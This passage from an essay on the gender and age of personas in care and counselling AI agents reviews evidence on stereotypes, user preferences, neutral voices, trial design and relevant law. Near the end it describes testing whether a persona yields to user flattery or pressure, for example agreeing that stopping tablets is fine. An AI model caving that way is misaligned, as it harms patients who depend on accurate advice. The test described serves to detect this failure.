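There is no direct evidence on how people treat human carers after using an agent. Critics point instead to how people treat the agents. Vijeyarasa describes a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male agent and 2% for a robot without a gender. The male agent's share was 8 percentage points higher than the robot's and 8 points lower than the female agent's, so human likeness may matter as much as gender. She also mentions a Brazilian bank whose female chatbot received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but this figure is hard to interpret without the total number of messages.

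None of these figures measures how the same users treat women. Vijeyarasa presents the spread of this behaviour to offline life as a risk rather than a finding, and Hook and Sassine argue for it from science fiction and feminist theory. Rudeness to a machine could become a habit that carries over to people. But someone who swears at a printer doesn't usually treat people that way, and the same may be true of users who are rude to an agent.

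### Childlike companions and missing older experts

Care agents can convey stereotypes about age through the characters they play, the way they speak to older users, or the absence of older characters. The most visible case is the childlike companion. Weßel and colleagues describe Buddy, a 56-centimetre-tall robot with the build and face of a toddler, which its maker advertises as a "little helper" for grandparents and invites customers to "adopt". Hyodol, a talking doll for older people in South Korea, plays a grandchild.

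The designers do this deliberately, to get people to accept the machine. A marketing specialist told Weßel and colleagues that the specialist's company had followed the example of Hello Kitty, the Japanese cartoon cat. Another said that people are always nice to children and try to support them, and that the robot Pepper benefits from this. Weßel and colleagues warn that this could become manipulation if it lures reluctant people into using a robot against their own preferences.

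Childlike design is not always infantilising, though. An older man who reminds a doll to go to bed takes the adult's role, and someone who spends all day receiving help may enjoy being needed. The objection is stronger if relatives or staff see him with the doll and start treating him as a child, or if he is given a doll when he would rather talk about politics. All 16 interviewees were professionals, so the interviews don't show how older users feel about this.

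Patronising speech treats the user as a child, typically by combining short sentences and exaggerated cheerfulness with endearments such as "sweetie". Short sentences can help someone who has trouble with hearing or memory, but an agent that uses them with everybody over 70 is treating age as a disability. Endearments don't make instructions clearer. Language models can produce this tone without being asked, since some American adults found the replies of feminine personas infantilising. This doesn't show that models talk down to older users in particular, but a service could test for that by changing only the user's stated age.

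The third problem, the shortage of older expert characters, is harder to document. Mercado and colleagues report how many characters were of each gender and how many matched the users' ethnicity, but not how old the characters appeared. MIT Technology Review describes most voice assistants as young women, which is consistent with a shortage, but it gives no count for characters used in care.

The design of Sylvia shows how designers can overlook an older expert. The patients already had nurses, so ter Stal and colleagues didn't want a second medical expert and made Sylvia a "semiexpert" with some experience of chronic disease. They gave her a lung disease so that patients would identify with her, but chose mild asthma to keep her stories from becoming too negative. An older woman who had lived with serious lung disease for twenty years would have been more like these patients and could have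 taught them a lot. Her experience would have been invented, as Sylvia's asthma was. Egbert's higher ratings for authority are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that patients would reject an older expert.

Ageism, or prejudice and stereotyping based on age, can affect the care human therapists provide. Beresford and Zweig (2025), in *The Potential Effects of Therapist Ageism on Older Adults’ Therapy Outcomes*, reviewed 15 studies published since 2000. Many were analogue studies, in which therapists respond to a hypothetical client instead of a real one. Therapists were less willing to treat older adults, offered them different and potentially less effective therapies, and expected them to improve less. Therapists who held stereotypical attitudes also expected weaker working relationships, and their patients reported poorer ones.

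The patients' reports matter most here because, as Beresford and Zweig acknowledge, therapists may treat real clients differently from hypothetical ones. The reports don't prove that the stereotypes caused the poor relationships, but for age there is at least some evidence linking beliefs about a group to worse care. If childlike agents led therapists or families to expect less of older people, the consequences could be serious. However, none of the experiments described so far measured attitudes to older people after anyone had used an agent, so the earlier steps of the argument are even less tested for age than for gender.

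### Replies to the charge

A patient who was abused by a man may be able to talk only to a female agent, which is a decisive reason not to ban female agents. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female *by default*, which would still let her choose one. Vijeyarasa also accepts that some assistants help women, even ones with a female persona, and cites Kenyan chatbots that improved young people's access to sexual and reproductive health information.

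The conflict is sharper with more radical proposals, such as making some users uncomfortable in order to challenge stereotypes. Weßel and colleagues conclude that this may be justified if one gives enough weight to justice for marginalised groups. It would be hard to defend for the abused patient, who would certainly suffer serious harm for a social gain that depends on several untested steps. A user who merely assumes that women are kinder has a weaker claim to their preferred persona, and *Robot's Gendering Trouble* asks whether designers must follow a preference that comes from a discriminatory view of society. A service could reasonably start such a user with a different persona, as long as the user can change it.

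Defenders of female agents can also reply that one agent has very little influence compared with the rest of culture. An adult patient has met female nurses, watched hospital dramas and grown up in a family, so a few hours with Molly probably add little. This is persuasive about the harm from each user, but the benefit to each user is also small: Liao's female agents raised willingness to continue by only about 0.14 standard deviations. A service with a million users multiplies both by a million, so the small effect per person doesn't tell us which is larger. The reply is also weaker for children, who have had less exposure to the rest of culture.

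If agents can strengthen stereotypes, they should also be able to weaken them. A counter-stereotypical persona has an age or gender that goes against what people expect for the role, such as a gentle male carer or an older woman who explains new technology. The children's cartoon supports this idea about as well as it supports the claim that agents strengthen stereotypes, since its two versions had effects of similar size. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021), a robot that broke with the usual norms when responding to abuse seemed more credible to girls and reduced gender bias in boys. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the version that girls found more credible answered with an argument, and boys found it no less credible than the other versions.

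But unlike a robot that argues against sexism, a gentle male counsellor only sets an example. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* also describes a later study in which presenting a robot as a man or a woman made no difference to people's first impressions, but did affect their impressions after they had seen it discuss gender stereotypes. This suggests that what a robot says may matter more than its persona. The cartoon is also an imperfect guide for care, because it put female robots in masculine jobs and never showed a male robot looking after someone. Even among children, such examples have uneven effects. *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children’s Gender Flexibility* describes a four-month study in which stories about less stereotypical play changed what girls played with but not what boys played with.

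The remaining reply is that services shouldn't take comfort away from patients for a social gain that nobody has demonstrated. There is some comfort to lose, because people feel more attached to technology with a gender, according to research by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason described in PsyPost. Their project included an analysis of 9,767 customer reviews of vacuum cleaners. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, still urges designers not to exploit stereotypes, even if this makes interactions worse in the short term. That advice is convincing only if the long-term harm is real and larger than the loss of comfort.

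For most users, though, the loss would probably be small. Nobody has shown that a female persona improves symptoms, and Sylvia had problems despite fitting the stereotype. After three weeks, patients were less likely to follow its advice than they had expected to be at the start (p = .01), and only one of the eleven finished its small talk. Patients complained about impersonal messages and inappropriate feedback. The study had no male or older agent for comparison, so the persona may not have been at fault, but it clearly didn't make up for the poor feedback.

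Stereotypes can make people say less. *Gender and Robots* describes an experiment in which people assumed that a female robot knew more about dating than a male one, and used more words to explain dating norms to the male robot. Someone who expects Molly to understand at once may likewise leave out details they would give Robert.

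## How can a care service keep the benefit and limit the harm?

A service that wants a persona doesn't have to give everybody Molly. It has at least five options:

| Design | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed persona | Suits the largest group of users, and the service tests only one persona | Everyone else has to accept it, and all users see the same stereotype |
| Menu with nothing preselected | People who care get the persona they want | An extra step before the first conversation, and more personas to test |
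| Random default that users can change | Users as a group see men and women equally often in the role | About half of those who care start with the wrong persona |
| Neutral or ambiguous persona | Gives users less to attach a stereotype to | Many users perceive a gender anyway, and some dislike the result |
| Non-human character | Spares users who can't talk to a human face of a certain kind | Can seem childish, and users may still think of it as male or female |

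### A fixed persona, a menu or a random default

A fixed persona makes sense if it works better than the alternatives for nearly everyone, but the evidence doesn't show that any one gender does. People were slightly more willing to continue with Liao's female agents. However, *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people trusted female-sounding assistants more with critical health information, such as medication instructions, but were more willing to share personal information with robots with male voices. A service that can offer only one persona therefore has little reason to insist on a young woman. An agent that only writes may not need a gender. In the text experiment by Han and colleagues, people did not rate "the manager" significantly differently from a manager described as "she" or "he".

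The case for a menu comes mostly from human therapy, where clients who got what they asked for dropped out less often. A chatbot study, *Rethinking feminized service bots*, offers some support too. Its 1,064 participants used a banking chatbot for tasks such as finding out opening hours, and those who said they had perceived the gender they preferred also said they were more willing to use it. Participants chose their ideal design from abstract icons and human-like avatars that looked male, female or ambiguous. According to *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?*, a summary from the researchers' university, men preferred a female-looking chatbot more strongly than women did, and women were more open to ambiguous designs.

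That last result supports letting users choose a persona over giving everyone the same one, even a neutral one. But people named their ideal only after using the chatbot, so some who liked it may have described a similar one. The result also may not carry over from asking a bank for its opening hours to telling someone about a panic attack.

Brennan and Cheong object to a menu that offers the same agent in two voices, because it becomes a "referendum on gender". They would rather offer a second character. I think they are right about users who want a certain manner, but users who want a woman in order to feel safe need the same good counsellor with a different voice. A service could satisfy both groups by asking one question about the voice or name and another about manner (gentle or direct, for example). A user could then choose a gentle man or a blunt woman, and would not have to choose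 a woman to get a gentle agent.

A random default makes about half the coaches male, so a small majority preference doesn't make every coach female. Google took this approach in 2019, when new users of Google Assistant in several countries had an equal chance of starting with either of two voices. But a random default ignores the preferences of users who care about gender. If users cared about an agent's gender as often as the English and Welsh patients cared about a therapist's, roughly 149 in 1,000 would start with a persona they didn't want. Most could change it in a few seconds, but someone who can't talk to a male face might close the app before doing so.

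Combining the two designs removes most of this drawback. The service asks whether the user would prefer a woman, a man or something else, includes "I don't mind" as an answer, and chooses the persona at random only for people who give that answer. If users resemble those patients, the service would still randomise most of them, and could learn whether the persona makes any difference to people who don't mind.

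### Users perceive a gender that nobody set

People may still see an agent with a neutral persona as male or female, because designers control only the cues and not how people interpret them. For example, in research on ChatGPT that Bazazi and colleagues cite, the perceived gender could shift from male to female when people heard about abilities such as emotional support. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, found that people saw ChatGPT as male by default in five studies with 1,552 people in total. Those studies concerned an early version of ChatGPT, but Fadaei and colleagues also found a slight masculine lean in current models with neutral instructions.

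This is awkward for a counselling app, because it advertises emotional support. Leaving out the name, face and pronoun would avoid endorsing the stereotype that comforting people is women's work, but wouldn't stop users from applying it.

Listeners may also hear a gender-neutral voice as male or female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, found that listeners tended to hear an ambiguous voice as the gender they associated with the topic. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) describes an experiment with Quinn, the voice Apple offers as a gender-neutral option for Siri. Listeners tended to rate Quinn as female-sounding, especially when they also saw a portrait of a woman that was unrelated to the task. A photograph of a female nurse on an app's home page could therefore lead users to hear a neutral voice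 as female.

Voices that earlier studies validated as gender-ambiguous may not sound ambiguous to new listeners. In *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, De Cet (2026) asked 180 people to judge six such voices, and they consistently heard only three as ambiguous. Voices slightly below the midpoint between typical male and female pitch tend to sound ambiguous, but breathiness, resonance and accent also affect the impression, so a designer can't produce an ambiguous voice by adjusting pitch alone.

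### What neutral voices and faces achieve

Ambiguous voices make people less likely to assign a gender to a robot. Torre and Lagerstedt, in *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*, showed 111 people videos of a robot whose body and job matched or clashed with gender stereotypes. They found evidence that an ambiguous voice can reduce how strongly people gender such a robot. De Cet had people listen to a robot describe a job, such as security guard or secretary, and then draw the robot they imagined. Participants gave the drawing a gender less often after hearing an ambiguous voice than after hearing a male or female one. Some still drew a man when an ambiguous voice described the gender-neutral job of tour guide.

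Perceiving less gender is only a first step, though. A service wants to know whether users of an ambiguous agent expect less gentleness from women, or insult the agent less, and De Cet lists the effect on stereotyping as a question for future work. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment gives a reason for doubt. Bazazi and colleagues included partners labelled as not identifying with any gender, and when participants defected against these partners, they did so to exploit them in 36.7% of cases. That is less than for female partners but twice the figure for male ones. (The comparison combines human and AI partners, and "doesn't identify with a gender" is a statement about identity, which may affect people differently from a label that leaves gender out.)

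Users may also like a neutral voice less. In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) played six ambiguous voices to 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in Britain. Listeners generally preferred the one male and one female voice included as attention checks. Two voices are too few to show that gendered voices are better, since these may just have been good recordings. The ambiguous voices also varied in ways unrelated to gender. Four averaged about 130 to 160 hertz in pitch, but one averaged 248, and the accents included American, British and Indian English.

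Non-binary listeners trusted the gender-ambiguous voices less than men and women did and felt more aversion to them, even though such voices are often meant to include non-binary people. Telling listeners beforehand that the voices were ambiguous made no significant difference overall, but it made non-binary listeners slightly more critical. De Cet suggests this may be because "ambiguous" can seem to imply that non-binary people are vague or undecided.

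*Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century*, an earlier study by Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues, found the opposite. The team developed a synthetic voice called Sam with non-binary and transgender people, and non-binary respondents rated it well above the masculine and feminine voices for trust and intelligence. Among the 1,010 people surveyed, those with a preference mostly wanted a voice of their own gender, though between 23% and 36% had no preference. De Cet and colleagues included Sam among their six voices. It was the most evenly ambiguous in their check, but it was also one of the voices people trusted less. So involving non-binary people in the design doesn't guarantee that others will welcome the voice, and people won't necessarily trust a voice because it sounds ambiguous.

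Results for faces are similar. Reina and colleagues showed 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people three masculine, three feminine and three neutral computer-generated faces. The face's gender had no significant effect on how likeable, assertive, caring or attractive people found it, or on how willing they were to trust it and interact with it. Non-binary people rated all the faces lower than men and women did, including the neutral ones. On the seven-point scale for trust and willingness to interact, their ratings averaged 2.77, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

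Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer diverse, customisable avatars instead of searching for a neutral one. That may be good advice, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because participants didn't customise anything and the neutral faces did no worse than the others. The faces lacked gendered hair, make-up and clothes, which may be why gender had so little effect. A service that wants to weaken stereotypes could likewise give its agent a face without these cues. With only three faces of each kind, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, since a single unusual face would make up a third of its category.

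A service that offers an ambiguous voice also has to choose a label for it. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026), in *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, consider "neutral" misleading because listeners can nearly always find some sign of gender. They asked 18 non-binary Americans to label four synthetic voices based on speakers who don't fit the usual categories. Of the 72 labels, 39 went beyond male and female, most often "nonbinary" (nine) or "any gender" (seven). The other 33 did not, so even these listeners often heard a man or a woman. A menu could give each voice a number and a sample to play, which would avoid telling users what they are supposed to hear.

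### Owls, robots and pets

A non-human character solves a narrower problem than a neutral human one. It can help a patient for whom a man's face brings back abuse. The professionals who suggested a wise owl had such patients in mind. A non-human character also makes it harder for patients to forget that no person is listening, and it can't plausibly claim human experiences such as a divorce or a bad knee.

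The evidence on how well such characters work is thin but mildly encouraging. Liao's robot, Robbie, did about as well as the human characters on alliance and willingness to continue. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment in which giving the small robot NAO a male, female or neutral voice made no significant difference to people's attitudes, perhaps because NAO looks so little like a person. But people wrote less about their greatest fear to a drawing of a robot than to a picture of a woman, and hardly anyone in the German study by Ashrafi and colleagues chose the beaver.

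An animal persona can also take on a gender, because people tend to imagine robots as male. An owl called Oliver with a deep voice is still a male persona. For older users, a cartoon animal can be as patronising as a childlike robot, so it is safer as an option than as the default.

### How many people could a choice help?

The English and Welsh survey allows a rough estimate of how many more patients therapy might help if everyone had enough choice over their therapist's gender. Of the 14,279 patients who answered the question about the therapist's gender, Williams and colleagues counted 2,483 (17.4%, or 174 in every 1,000) for whom it was important but who had not had enough choice. The share of these patients who said therapy helped was 19 percentage points lower than among those who cared and had enough choice. If lack of choice caused the whole gap, giving everyone enough choice would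 lead another 174 × 0.19, or about 33 patients in every 1,000, to say therapy helped.

This figure is best read as an upper limit, because the survey can't show that the lack of choice caused the gap. A calculation based on experiments gives a smaller number. If the 174 patients gained the 0.28 standard deviations that Swift and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, the share reporting help would rise from 68% to about 77%, or 16 more patients per 1,000. The true figure could be close to zero, since the stricter meta-analysis by Windle and colleagues found no significant improvement in symptoms.

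These figures are all hard to apply to software. A patient may see the same therapist for months and have no easy way to change, while a user can leave an app immediately. Some reasons for wanting a woman, such as shared experience, don't apply to an agent. The survey also asked whether people had enough choice, not whether they got the gender they wanted. Some of the 2,483 may have wanted a woman, been given no say and seen a woman anyway. They may have lacked the chance to decide, which a menu would provide even if the agent's gender had no effect.

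The estimate does help a service judge how much trouble a menu is worth. About 83% of all surveyed patients said therapy helped. If an extra screen made 40 in every 1,000 users give up, and they found no help elsewhere, about 33 people would miss out on therapy that would have helped them. That would cancel even the most optimistic estimate of the gain. On the smaller estimate of 16, losing 2% of users would cancel it. So the question should be short and easy to skip, and the service should count how many people leave at that screen.

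### How large a trial has to be

Suppose a service wants to know whether Molly and Robert differ by 0.2 standard deviations on some measure, such as willingness to continue. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.2, the service needs 392 people, or about 400, for each persona. If a fifth of the participants are likely to drop out, it has to recruit about 500 for each.

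Testing gender matching takes more people because it is an interaction, in which the effect of the agent's gender depends on the user's. Suppose women rate Molly 0.2 standard deviations above Robert and men rate the two equally. To detect this, the trial has to measure Molly's lead separately among women and among men, then subtract one from the other. Each lead is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the trial needs four times as many people, about 3,200 instead of 800.

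The number of people a trial needs depends on what "an effect of 0.2" refers to. If women favour Molly by 0.2 and men favour Robert by 0.2, the preference for Molly differs by 0.4 between women and men, and 800 people are enough. Similarity-attraction predicts this full pattern, but most of the evidence on men suggests they don't favour male agents so consistently, so a trial should plan for a smaller difference.

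Measuring behaviour can require more participants than collecting ratings, because whether someone still uses the app carries less information than a score from 1 to 100. If 50% of Robert's users and 56% of Molly's still use the app after a month, a study needs nearly 1,100 people per persona to detect the difference.

Most studies are much smaller. Ashrafi and colleagues had 47 participants, who each rated six characters. *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure*, by Rese and Witthohn, studied both a chatbot's gender and gender matching with 300 people. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect a difference between personas of about 0.32 standard deviations, but an interaction only if it is about 0.65. De Cet and colleagues calculated their sample size of 222 in advance, but they aimed to detect a medium-sized effect. The text experiment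 by Han and colleagues is a rare exception, with roughly 386 people for each of its three gender labels. A small study would therefore probably find no benefit from matching even if a modest one existed. Significant results from small studies are also likely to exaggerate the effect, because only large differences reach statistical significance.

### Changing one cue at a time

Even a large trial can't isolate the effect of one cue if Molly and Robert differ in five ways. In the text experiment, Han and colleagues varied gender only through the words for the manager. The same approach works for other cues. To test age, a service could show the same woman's face at 28 and 62, with a name common in both generations, since "Molly" and "Barbara" would suggest different ages on their own. To test voice, it could alter a single recording and leave the accent and pace unchanged. It should use several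 faces or voices of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on a single example, and ask people at the end what age and gender they perceived. If half the users of the "neutral" version thought it was a woman, the trial didn't make the comparison its designers intended.

With a language model, the name on the screen and the description given to the model can each have an effect. A trial can separate them with four groups:

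| | Model told to be Molly | Model told to be Robert |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees "Molly"** | Ordinary Molly | Robert's replies under Molly's name |
| **User sees "Robert"** | Molly's replies under Robert's name | Ordinary Robert |

Comparing the rows shows how users react to the label, and comparing the columns shows how the instruction changes the replies. The replies must not mention the agent's name or gender, or the mixed groups won't make sense. If Molly's advantage comes from the instruction, the service can write those better replies into every persona and doesn't need a woman's name to get them.

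Before involving users, a service can run the swap test on the model alone. Brennan and Cheong suggest adding social pressure, for instance a user who rejects a correct answer, flatters the agent or asks it to approve a bad plan. Each such message needs a calm version of the same situation, so that the service can see how the pressure changes the agent's answer. If Molly agrees under pressure that it's fine to stop the tablets and Robert doesn't, Molly is the worse counsellor, however much users like the conversation.

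In a trial of preferences, researchers also have to ask all participants what they want before randomly choosing who gets it. This avoids the unfair comparison in the free-choice experiment with four chatbot roles.

The trial should record harms as carefully as benefits:

- *In the conversation.* Sexual or abusive messages, which the researchers should remove before they count words as disclosure, and signs of danger that the agent missed.
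- *For the user.* Distress caused by the persona, growing dependence, and mistaken beliefs that the agent is human or that its life story is true. People who leave should get a chance to give the reason.
- *For other people.* Attitudes to women, men and older people, measured before the trial, at the end and some weeks later, with a group that uses an agent without a persona for comparison.

Averages can hide most of these harms. The lower trust among non-binary listeners would have been almost invisible in an ordinary sample, where they might make up one person in a hundred. An average could also hide how survivors of abuse respond. The people running a trial can't recruit enough members of every small group to compare personas within each, but they can interview some members and look at every serious complaint.

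### What the law requires

Most of the rules that affect personas in December 2026 concern whether users are told that an agent is software. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. A photograph and the name "Robert, 62" make it less obvious, so a service that adds a persona should expect to need a clear notice as well. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The age in question is the user's, so a companion's childlike appearance alone would not break this rule, though a childlike companion that got a lonely man to spend his savings might.

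California has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. One, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their human-like features and their ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. A persona could therefore help bring a care agent under the law. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders for users of any age.

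The other Californian law, AB 489, bans AI systems from using terms that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. A counsellor called "Dr. Change", like the expert in the experiment on chatbot roles, would be risky there. It is less clear whether the ban covers a white coat without a title, which matters because the characters dressed as doctors were the most popular in the study by Ashrafi and colleagues. Illinois has gone further since August 2025. Whatever the agent's age or gender, companies there may not offer therapy by AI, and licensed therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients.

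None of these laws specifies which age or gender an agent may present, or requires a service to offer a choice. The closest thing to a rule on gender is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by its member states in November 2021. Under it, governments should ensure that AI systems don't carry over gender stereotypes, but it isn't binding and doesn't settle whether Molly is acceptable. General laws on discrimination or consumer protection could apply, for example if a service gave some groups of users worse advice. American states have been passing chatbot laws quickly, so a service has to check the current text wherever its users live.

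### What developers do with their own assistants

The large developers mostly avoid describing their assistants as male or female, though some have given them gendered voices. Asked about its gender, Siri has answered "I am genderless. Like cacti." De Cet and colleagues argue that such statements are not enough, because names like Siri, Alexa and Cortana still lead many people to think of a woman. In 2021, Apple stopped giving new English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice. It later added one called Quinn.

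Anthropic's constitution for Claude refers to the model as "it", and describes this as a provisional choice for a new kind of entity. But Anthropic lets businesses give the model a persona, and Google's speech tools let businesses filter voices by perceived gender. So a care service that builds Molly on one of these systems can't attribute her gender to the developer.
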